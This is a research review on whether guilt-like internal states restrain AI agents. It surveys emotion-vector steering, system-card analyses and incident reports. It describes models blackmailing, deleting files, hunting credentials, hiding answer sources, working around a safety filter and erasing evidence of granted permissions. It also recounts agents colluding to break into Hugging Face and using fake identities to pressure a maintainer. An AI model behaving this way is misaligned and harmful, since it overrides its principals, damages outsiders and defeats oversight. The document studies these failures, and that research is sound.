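In the blackmail and cheating experiments, Anthropic reports steering with desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, but not with guilt. Nervousness comes closest to a restraint, because reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common. However, nervousness can stop people for reasons unrelated to the victim, such as the risk of getting caught.

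In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who already spend a lot, and the "angry" vector becomes active throughout the model's reasoning. This suggests that harm to people outside the conversation can activate an emotion representation before the model answers. But anger at a request is different from guilt about helping with it, and a single example can't show how often this happens.

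The blackmail scenario also shows that representing a victim's distress does not necessarily protect the victim. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet, and again when the model considered its own position and decided to blackmail the executive. Even if the model represents other people's desperation and its own with the same vector, as this suggests, that did not protect the executive.

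The vectors are also local, meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write. While the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to representing the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can recover what was active at earlier tokens by looking back at them. Anything like guilt about a deletion could therefore return only while the deletion was still in the context window, which would make the model unreliable at repairing the damage.

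A local state could be enough for restraint if it arises at the right moment. In ordinary chat, activity at the last token before a reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of .87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (.59). The timing and tracking tests for an agent would need to measure the "guilty" vector in the same way, just before a tool call.

Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions because models acting as assistants often express them. They don't regard emotions as special, since the same method would probably find vectors for hunger or soreness, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

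### Replications on open models

*Gemotions*, a self-published replication, applied the method to Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. It used the same 171 emotions, with 171,000 stories written by a different Google model. The vectors had a similar structure. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions lay at opposite ends of the main axis, and near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" pointed in almost the same direction.

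Guilt fell into a group of ten emotions that also included shame, self-criticism, envy and resentment. Guilt tends to make people help the person they have wronged, whereas envy and resentment tend to do the opposite, so steering an agent with the group's average could easily make it behave worse.

The replication of the blackmail result is weak. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. All the differences are in the expected direction. But each condition had only 100 runs, and even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So for open models, the evidence that emotion vectors exist is stronger than the evidence that they influence harmful behaviour.

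### A direction for pain

Guilt depends on harm to someone else, so it matters whether models represent another's pain the way they represent their own. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models from five families. Their definition of pain includes grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values.

They built the direction from 200 sentences, half about painful situations and half, the controls, about other things, such as threats, anger, decay and sunlight on skin. As in Anthropic's method, they subtracted one average from the other and removed the main directions in which the control sentences varied. They then tested it on 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or threatened to shut it down. In others, the user was bereaved, abused, injured or in crisis. The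 rest were neutral.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | The user's suffering | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

The figures are averages over the 25 models, in standard deviations from each model's mean across all the conversations. In every model, the pain direction was more active when the user attacked the model than when the user was suffering. It was least active when the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone (−1.43), even less than in casual chat.

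Fear and negative emotion tended in the opposite direction from pain, but the pattern was not an exact reversal. Both were far more active when the user attacked the model than in neutral conversation, and negative emotion differed by only 0.06 between the model's troubles and the user's.

Part of the contrast also comes from how Tagliabue and colleagues built the pain direction. Their control sentences included fear and anger, so subtracting them removed much of what pain shares with those emotions. When they compared pain with neutral text, the direction's similarity to negative emotion rose from .21 to .77 (1 would mean an identical direction). The pain row in the table therefore describes what is distinctive about pain. A direction that kept the shared part might respond more to the user's suffering.

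Vocabulary alone does not explain the result. Static word vectors separated painful sentences from the controls, but they did not reproduce the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the rise along the pain direction, measured against neutral conversation, fell by about half, although the wording was nearly the same.

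It is less clear that the pain belongs to the model. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, with the assistant speaking every line and the user about to reply, and the pattern hardly changed (+0.46 for harm and −0.52 for suffering). The pattern also held when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. The direction may track the pain of whoever is about to speak, whether or not that is the assistant.

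### What the pain direction implies for empathy

The simplest counterpart to affective empathy would be a state that becomes active both when someone harms the model and when somebody else suffers. The pain direction does not fit this description. Fear and negative emotion come closer, since they rise in both cases. But when the user suffers, they may rise because the model recognises that suffering, which is cognitive empathy. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest only that this recognition might allow empathy-like behaviour.

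A model could give weight to a volunteer's trouble without representing it as its own, so the lack of a shared representation doesn't show that it is callous. People's brains also seem to represent their own pain and other people's by partly separate patterns, and Crockett's participants held back from shocking strangers without any clear sign that they shared the pain.

Empathic concern may be a more promising candidate. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "loving" vector rose just before the model's reply in every scenario where they compared the user's emotions with the assistant's. These included one about a boring report and another about ancient honey, so the vector is not tracking anyone's need very closely. It may reflect a generally warm manner towards users, which would not protect a charity outside the conversation.

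None of the categories in *The Pain Axis* was designed to show the model harming a third party. The closest to guilt is a set of conversations in which the user accuses the model of moral failure. These raised the pain direction (+0.48) along with fear and negative emotion, and the words that the pain direction promotes include "guilt" and "shame". This resembles the "guilt from blame" in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model because it depends on an accuser, whereas the access log on a shared drive contains no accusation. Adding the pain direction also made some models choose destructive options far more often, so more pain would be a poor substitute for guilt.

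### Emotion and punishment

Psychologists have also studied emotion in models from the outside, by asking them for ratings and observing their choices. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer gains nothing by doing this, so punishing is a way to side with a wronged stranger.

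The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants run on four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each participant, human or simulated, rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt before deciding whether to punish. The more unpleasant the feeling, the more likely they were to punish. After controlling for cost, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −.19 in people, −.73 in o3-mini and −.62 in DeepSeek-R1. The models also punished more than people did, and DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing were about 45 times those of people.

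People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as punishment cost more. Models mostly went straight from accepting an equal split to punishing one of 16 to 14, and the cost affected their decisions less. As the cost rose, emotion mattered less in people's decisions but more in those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

Both people and models also punished more when they had to rate their emotions than when they did not, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that an emotional state inside the model drives its choices, and as ruling out that the link between emotion and punishment merely reflects the training text. Neither conclusion follows, because a model that has just written a very negative rating has it in its context window, and a good imitator of human text would make its next answer consistent with that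 rating. To check whether any rating task would have the same effect, the researchers gave some participants a maths question instead, but they report this comparison only for people.

The setup also encouraged imitation of people, because each simulated participant received the age, gender and psychological scores of a real one. The simulated participants' indifference to losing points is less surprising given that the points were worth nothing to them, while people could lose a hundredth of a yuan for each point.

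Even if the models' outrage was real in the functional sense, it led them to harm the wrongdoer rather than restrain themselves. An agent that readily punishes others' unfairness may still delete the charity's folder, because nobody looks like a wrongdoer until the agent acts.

### Remorse as an excuse

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested how emotion words affect moral ratings. They took 4,678 disputed situations from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added a phrase naming a feeling to each. For example, they added "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

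Pleasant emotions usually raised the ratings and unpleasant ones usually lowered them. The effect was largest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points, and was only +0.12 and −0.24 in GPT-5.1. Another set of situations included some claims that were clearly reasonable and others that were clearly not. Adding an emotion reversed their ranking in up to 20% of cases for the most susceptible model, but in 3 or 4% for GPT-5.1.

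Remorse was an exception among the unpleasant emotions because it made the act more acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that models have learned to treat remorse as a sign that someone recognises their wrongdoing, which often earns forgiveness. They also report that people did not show the models' overall pattern. On average, people rated the acts slightly more acceptable whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, but the study asked only four people, who disagreed considerably with one another.

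This experiment concerns how models judge other people's emotions, since the feelings belong to the narrator. It still suggests a risk for agents that reason in writing. An agent might write that it regrets any inconvenience to the folder's users, then judge the deletion more acceptable because it has expressed guilt. Researchers could test this by giving a model its own plan to delete the folder, with and without a sentence of regret, and asking whether it should go ahead.

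### Whether function is enough

Zare concludes that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts and does not establish complete artificial emotions. Some philosophers would call an agent without real emotions dangerous, however well it knows the rules. In *Moral Appearances* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh compared robots that follow moral rules but feel nothing to psychopaths, who can know what is wrong without caring about it.

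Coeckelbergh did not think this ruled out moral robots. People cannot inspect one another's feelings and rely on appearances instead, so he argued that a robot that learned to appear to have emotions might be moral enough to join human society. That would be a weak safeguard for the charity, because nobody is there to see whether an agent appears remorseful when it clears a drive at night, and models that refuse a harmful request in words often carry it out through their tools.

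A better reply relies on what happens inside the system. Psychopaths are dangerous because other people's suffering has too little influence on what they do. If an internal state reliably made an agent hold back from harming people, the agent would not share this defect, whether or not it felt anything. By the same standard, Qwen3-8B resembles Coeckelbergh's robots quite closely, since in *ManagerBench* it rated harms as severe but seldom avoided them.

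The comparison with psychopaths is also misleading about emotionless machines in one respect. A psychopath usually has desires, such as for money or excitement, that conflict with other people's interests. A system with no emotions might have no such desires. The agent on the shared drive is dangerous instead because its instructions cover the two terabytes but not the volunteers.

Someone who thinks feeling is essential could argue that guilt restrains people because it hurts. An employee cannot simply decide not to be bothered by it, whereas a state that doesn't hurt might stop restraining an agent as soon as a manager insists. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns the state's strength and persistence, which researchers can measure. They could repeat the instruction to delete the charity's files more and more forcefully and see when the agent complies. If the agent refused for as long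 as a conscientious employee would, its lack of feeling would not make the files any less safe.

Whether an AI system feels anything matters more after it has done harm than before. The coordinator may want whoever deleted the folder to be sorry, and an apology from a system that feels nothing may mean little to her. But Tagliabue and colleagues point out that pain-like states could matter for the model's own welfare. A firm that only wants to protect the charity therefore has a moral reason to prefer a state that restrains the system as guilt would, but without any suffering.

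## Whether these states hold agents back

An internal state would protect the charity only if it arose before the agent acted and made deleting the folder less likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, examines such states in sessions where the model deleted, overwrote or worked around things it should have left alone. Anthropic's researchers ran these analyses on several early versions and believe the final version takes such actions less often and does less damage when it does.

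Besides emotion vectors, the researchers used features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that each tend to stand for one concept. They found these by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activity from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers then label each feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly, so the label is a judgement about what the feature responds to. An emotion vector, by contrast, starts from a word such as "guilty".

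### A guilt feature that did not stop the act

In one training task, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the set-up, it had no tool for deleting them, so it planned to empty them instead. While it considered this, a feature that the researchers labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model emptied the files anyway.

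The feature was active early enough to have stopped the act, but the model went ahead anyway. One episode cannot show that the feature never restrains the model, partly because of how the researchers found the episode. They picked out transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, grouped them, and looked for groups with notable or worrying behaviour. A session in which the guilt feature rose and the model stopped to ask the user would have been less likely to catch their attention.

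Emptying the files was a valid solution, so Anthropic is concerned that training on the episode would reward the model for doing something it internally represented as wrong, and that the lesson might carry over to other restrictions. An employee could learn much the same thing if her manager praised her for a job she felt guilty about.

### Calmer agents did more damage

To find out which states affect destructive behaviour, the researchers collected real programming sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without proper authorisation. For example, it had overwritten another developer's work, deleted files without being asked, or changed a live database when the user had only asked a question. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there repeatedly, while they added various vectors to its activity or subtracted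 them.

The instructions, files and tools stayed the same throughout, as the restraint test requires. Besides emotion vectors, the researchers used persona vectors, which they make by contrasting the model's activity when it plays different characters.

| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
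| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful characters, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Vectors for pleasant emotions were more active, and those for unpleasant or careful states less active, just before a destructive action than just before the model stopped to think in an otherwise similar session.

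These states seem to affect how much damage the model does by changing how much it deliberates. The model was generally less likely to do something destructive when it reasoned in writing before acting. The researchers suspect that unpleasant emotions made it reason first, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate, and that pleasant ones made it act at once.

Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed and cheated less with that vector added. The two studies used different models, so the difference may mean little, but the harms also differed. Blackmail was a deliberate response to a threat, and calm may have made the threat less pressing. Most of the damage in the programming sessions came from treating an obstacle as something to get past, and a little worry might have helped there. An agent clearing a shared drive is more like the careless programmer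 than the blackmailer, so making it calmer for safety's sake might put the charity's folder at greater risk.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the card plots the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it. For example, the model might do damage in 55% of continuations with "peaceful" added and 25% with it subtracted. If it also did damage in 55% without steering, the whole effect would come from subtracting the vector. The test also used sessions that had already ended badly, so the rates would not apply to ordinary work.

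The card does not report steering with guilt in this experiment. Guilt is unpleasant, so it might make the model stop and think, as frustration did. But frustration and paranoia have nothing to do with a victim, so they may reduce damage only by slowing the model down. To test whether guilt restrains the model mainly when someone would be harmed, researchers would have to steer with it and include some files that nobody needs.

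### A feature with two effects

In another session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change, but submitting it required credentials the model lacked. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then began searching for credentials in parts of the system where it should not have looked. A feature the researchers labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals during the search, and most active when the model suggested its most intrusive step.

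The researchers varied this feature's strength and found that both increasing and reducing it made the search less common. When they reduced it, the model never considered the search and did the task by ordinary means. When they strongly increased it, the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

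Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. At low strength, the feature mainly activates the concept of the act. At high strength, its negative connotation activates what the researchers call a "guilt/refusal circuit", which can prevent the act.

The experiment supports the "refusal" part of that name better than the "guilt" part, because the researchers counted refusals. They also compared the feature with their emotion vectors, and the ten most similar were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions. However, the three closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which fit a reaction to someone else's wrongdoing better than guilt about one's own. Even these were only slightly similar to the feature (0.13, where 1 would mean an identical direction).

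Strengthening the feature may have made an ordinary task look like a request for dangerous code, which developers train models to refuse. That would be a simpler explanation than guilt. Researchers could compare the two explanations by strengthening the "guilt and shame" feature in the same session. If the model stopped and gave harm to somebody as its reason, that would favour guilt.

Either way, the unsteered model searched for the credentials while the feature was active, so the feature was not strong enough to stop it. A monitor that detected the feature could still warn a person. But the feature might not activate at all in the shared drive case, because the command that deletes the charity's folder looks the same as the one that deletes old wallpapers.

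### Features for excuses

Some features resemble the excuses people use to avoid blaming themselves. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably found the answer by accident. It then submitted the answer without disclosing where it came from, and gave a wider margin of error than necessary so that the result would not look suspicious.

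Two features that the researchers associate with rationalising theft and with "just following orders" were active while the model wrote that it had not meant to see the answer. The researchers suggest that the model treated this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. The "just following orders" label fits only loosely, since nobody had ordered the model to look. The explanation was also true of the search, and became an excuse only when the model used it to justify submitting the answer.

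The features became active after the accident but before the dishonest submission, so the order of events is clearer here than in most studies of people's excuses. Researchers could subtract the rationalisation feature before the submission and count how often the model admits the accident. If excuses relieve guilt in models, as they are thought to in people, the guilt feature should weaken as the rationalisation feature strengthens.

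In a second session, an automated safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then wrote a version that left the user to add the setting. It stopped only after the filter blocked that version too. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote the workaround. The researchers also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and its output described leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". That looks like shifting responsibility to the user, but the tool can invent details, and the researchers think the model may have considered its workaround legitimate.

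The researchers also found a case where the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and arranged for the evidence to erase itself. The model called its method "sneaky" but gave tidiness as the reason for the clean-up. Miceli and Castelfranchi's account of guilt allows for this kind of reaction in people who do not accept responsibility. Anthropic rarely saw such cover-ups, and saw none in the final version.

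### Later models

Anthropic's later cards report better behaviour in some respects, but models can still recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than the previous version, and was much less likely than any earlier model to keep quiet about flawed code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internal activity indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. The card also describes one case in which the model tried to present its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. The finding from early versions of Mythos Preview therefore also holds for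 a model that Anthropic later released.

A newer model may do less damage for reasons other than guilt. Researchers compared Mythos Preview before and after the later stages of its training, and found that destructive actions became modestly less common while cheating on tasks and going beyond instructions became more common. They had difficulty tracing these changes to particular internal states, but could trace some of them to training examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

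### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they hoped to learn how to fool the system that would score them.

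The agents often recognised that they were doing something they should not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what they did.

The reasoning that METR quotes barely mentions the people affected. The agents wrote about scope, permission and ethics in general, but not about the engineers who would have to deal with the intrusion or the customers whose private data they were copying. This is only suggestive, because METR published a small selection of the reasoning and does not report searching the transcripts for mentions of victims. METR could easily add such a search to the ones it ran for deception and for attempts to alert people.

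METR found a few cases of restraint. One agent concluded that another's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A second realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks" in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning. It still continued to use credentials it had no right to.

In the third case, an agent considered using someone else's email account to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried about contacting a "real researcher" and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected seems to have been the one that had earlier found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, so it was apparently more reluctant to deceive one researcher than to help break into a company.

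The identifiable victim effect would predict that contrast, since the researcher was a particular person and the company's customers were an unspecified group. But a model could also have learned a rule against "social engineering", which is a standard category of misconduct. A single case cannot show whether the model was acting out of concern for the researcher or following the rule.

No agent told a person about the attack. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no user to notify. None looked for another way to report it. One agent found a private key exposed in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the other agents.

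The agents treated one another much better. Those whose experiments had set off false alarms apologised on the message board and explained the mistake. Some gave up their own chance of completing a task so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to a risky experiment, then tried to put it off. When another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, it wrote that going ahead would be fairer, and apparently decided to do so.

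So these agents could notice and fix a problem they had caused for others, but the others were fellow agents. The collectivist employees studied by Chen and colleagues showed a similar loyalty to their own group. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing, which resembles the human excuse that responsibility is shared across a group. Training may explain part of this, because an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings. The other agents could also ask for help, give thanks and complain in messages that an agent would read, while Hugging Face's customers could not.

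METR relied heavily on another AI model to read the transcripts, and found that this model's descriptions tended to take the agent's viewpoint. That bias would probably make the agents look more conscientious than they were. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental OpenAI model that was never intended for release, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

### The open-source maintainer

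In a smaller incident later that month, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pressured a particular person. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking skills. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it.

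Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, caused no real-world harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The remaining 112 runs are weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that never thought of approaching outsiders did not have to hold itself back.

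The maintainer was an identifiable victim, a single person whom the agents were trying to influence directly, but this did not protect the maintainer. Fake supporters work only on someone who cares what other people think, so the agents presumably represented something about how the maintainer would react. If so, they had a little cognitive empathy and used it to apply pressure. We cannot tell from their actions alone whether they gave any weight to the maintainer's interests.

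AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when it detected unusual data transfers. AISI ended the tests itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as describing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

Out-Law reports that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, given the agents internet access and not told them what they were forbidden to do there. These unusually permissive conditions are good reasons not to expect the same rate of misconduct in ordinary use. But the missing prohibition is a poor excuse for the fake identities, because guilt is most useful where nobody has written a rule, and few employees would need to be told not to invent people to wear down a stranger.

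### Verdicts on the four tests

The evidence so far suggests that these states do not track harm to others. The guilt feature became active when the model emptied files it was supposed to delete, which harmed nobody. The feature may have responded to the missing tool as if it were a prohibition. The other features concern broken rules and risky code, and the Hugging Face agents wrote mostly about authorisation. States like these would protect outsiders best where a rule already existed, and no rule protects the charity's folder. None of these studies varied who would suffer while keeping the rules the same, and a study that did could change this conclusion.

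The test with the best support is timing, or whether the state arises early enough to affect the action. The guilt feature was active while the model was still considering its plan, and emotion vectors differed between steps that led to damage and steps that led to further thought. The guilt evidence comes from a single episode, so it shows that such a state can arise in time, but not that it usually does.

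The resampling experiment is good evidence that changing a model's internal states can make it less destructive. But the states that reduced damage were frustration, paranoia, carefulness and a strong sense of risk, which may be the general timidity that the restraint test was meant to exclude. Guilt has not passed the test, since in the one reported case where a guilt feature was active before the act, the model went ahead.

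Agents have the worst record on repairing harm they have caused. None of the Hugging Face agents alerted a person, and some early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. Opus 4.8's greater readiness to report flawed code is encouraging, but it concerns honesty towards the user it works for. The apologies on the message board suggest that agents can make amends when the injured party can complain.

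Researchers could use the charity's folder to test directly whether guilt leads an agent to repair harm. The agent would delete the folder, then come across the log of morning visits during another task, while the folder could still be recovered. The researchers would strengthen the guilt feature in half the runs and count how often the agent restored the folder and told the team that owned it.

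## Building guilt or empathy into agents

The states that agents acquire incidentally in training have not reliably restrained them, so designers could try to add a restraint deliberately. Some have given an agent a guilt score that rises when it does harm. Others have made people's welfare part of the agent's goal, or tried to change how a model represents other people.

### A guilt score for military robots

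Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, proposed using guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. They illustrated the idea with a battlefield example but thought it could also suit robots that care for elderly people. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later overview by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the method and makes clear that "guilt" here is only a number that changes what the robot does.

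After firing, the robot compares the damage with what it had predicted. If the damage was significantly worse, its guilt rises by

guilt = a × (σ₁d₁ + σ₂d₂ + σ₃d₃ + σ₄d₄ + τ − θ)

where each d is an amount of one kind of damage and each σ is the weight for that kind. The operator's criticism enters through τ, θ is a threshold set before the mission, and a is smaller for more important missions.

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb that is expected to cause no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building.

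| Kind of damage | Weight | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Any casualty gives maximum guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian deaths | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian deaths beyond what the mission allowed | 50 | 1 (size of the underestimate) | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the mission allowed | 25 | 1 (size of the underestimate) | 25 |

The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75 and guilt rises by 0.75 × 77 = 57.75 (the example leaves out τ and θ). Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, lowest for the most destructive, and 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, which disables every weapon, but the helicopter can still do reconnaissance. Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless the operator overrides it.

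Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism works as designed. The weights are still informative, because the two deaths contribute only 2 of the 77 points and nearly all the rest comes from the robot's mistaken prediction. If the robot had expected two deaths and the mission had allowed them, the deaths would have added only 1.5 to its guilt. The same damage would also produce half as much guilt on a high-importance mission as on a low-importance one. An employee makes a similar adjustment when she tells herself that the deadline justified the deletion.

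Anticipated guilt can stop a person before anyone is hurt, but this score has no effect until the civilians are dead. If an agent with such a score deleted the charity's folder and somebody reported the loss, the agent might then lose its permission to delete large folders, which would make the next client safer but come too late for the charity.

Designers could run the formula before the robot fires, using the damage it already predicts, but the result would be almost no guilt. The two largest components depend on the damage exceeding that prediction, and the expected damage cannot exceed the robot's own best estimate. To work beforehand, the formula would have to count the expected deaths themselves, much as people in economists' models weigh expected guilt against gain.

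In this design, a separate "ethical governor" restrains the agent before it acts by checking each attack against a list of rules. In another simulation, it blocks an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, but no such rule covers the charity's folder.

### "Cortisol" for language models

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested a guilt score on language models. In their game, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model each try to survive 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that taking its power is forbidden because it directly harms humans.

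In the hardest version, each agent starts with 10 units of power and needs 12.5. The battery holds 10, so all four can survive if each takes 2.5. In the two easier versions, the agents start with all the power they need.

Mohammadi and Yavari first ran 11 models without a guilt score, ten times in each version, which accounts for 330 of the 570 runs they report. In the hardest version, Claude 3.5 Haiku took power from the grid about once in ten games, and only 45% of its agents survived. Gemini 2.0 Flash took it 36 times per game, and still took it about 25 times when it did not need extra power.

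They then gave two of the worst-behaved models a score called "cortisol". It jumps to its maximum of 10 when an agent takes power from the grid, then falls by one each turn. While it is high, the program adds a message to the agent's prompt. The message describes a strong sense of guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second score, "endorphin", rises when agents share power or gather at a discussion table, and produces a message about satisfaction. In one condition, the program also kept a written memory of each offence and the guilt that followed.

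The table shows how many times per game the four agents took power from the grid. In the "told in advance" condition there were no scores, and the prompt stated at the start that the agent would feel guilty afterwards.

| Model and version | No guilt | Told in advance | Both scores | Both scores and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
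| Gemini 2.0 Flash, easiest | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, hardest | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, easiest | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The scores greatly reduced the harm, and most of the reduction came from the cortisol score, which represented guilt. In the hardest version, Gemini took power 33.1 times with the endorphin score alone and 8.8 times with the cortisol score alone.

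The models were probably not responding to anything like a state of guilt, though. The score is kept outside the model, which receives only a sentence that includes what to do about the feeling, and this is very close to an instruction. Mohammadi and Yavari describe the scores as far more effective than the prompt alone, but this is clearly true in only one of the six comparisons, Qwen in the hardest version. In the other five, the prompt alone, given in advance, worked about as well or better. Adding the memory to the scores usually helped further, but no condition added it to the prompt alone, so the benefit may have come from reminding the agent what it had done.

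A better test would tell some agents that they feel guilty, without mentioning making amends, and order others to stop, without mentioning feelings. Researchers could also measure the activation of the model's guilt vector just before each choice. If the order worked as well as the guilt message and the activation hardly changed, the emotional language would be unnecessary.

Agents that knew about the guilt in advance sometimes accepted it in exchange for what they gained. One planned to take power from the grid and then relieve its guilt by giving some to another agent. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality" and regard guilt that comes only afterwards as more authentic, but such guilt can't protect the first victim. With both scores and the memory, Qwen's agents took power an average of 3.9 times per game in the hardest version, with little variation between games. Since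 there were four agents, it looks as if each offended once and then stopped. They could have stopped because one offence gave an agent enough power to survive, but agents without a guilt score had kept going after that point.

Guilty agents made amends to one another, with apologies and offers of power, but returned nothing to the hospitals. The game gave them no way to return power to the grid, so the results don't show whether they would have.

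The program also has to identify harmful acts. In DECIDE-SIM, taking power from the grid has its own command, which the designers labelled a major ethical violation. The shared drive has no separate command for harmful deletions, so a program like this would have no way to detect when to raise the score.

Making an agent feel bad might also make it behave worse, as adding the pain direction did in some models. There was little sign of this in DECIDE-SIM, where agents with both scores offended much less and at least 95% of them survived. But a sentence in a prompt is a mild intervention, and the result may not hold for a stronger one inside the model. If the guilt score never falls, a storage agent that wrongly concluded it had destroyed somebody's files might also be unable to delete even plain duplicates for the rest of the job.

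### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Designers can also build concern for others into what an agent learns to pursue. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns the value of each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. If the reward covers only the task, the agent learns to ignore everyone else.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, added an estimate of another's welfare. In simplified form, their agent chooses the action with the highest

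β × (value to the agent) + (1 − β) × (value to the agent if it were in the other's place)

where β is selfishness. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 only the other. To estimate the second value, the program swaps the two in the agent's picture of the world and applies what the agent has learned about its own rewards.

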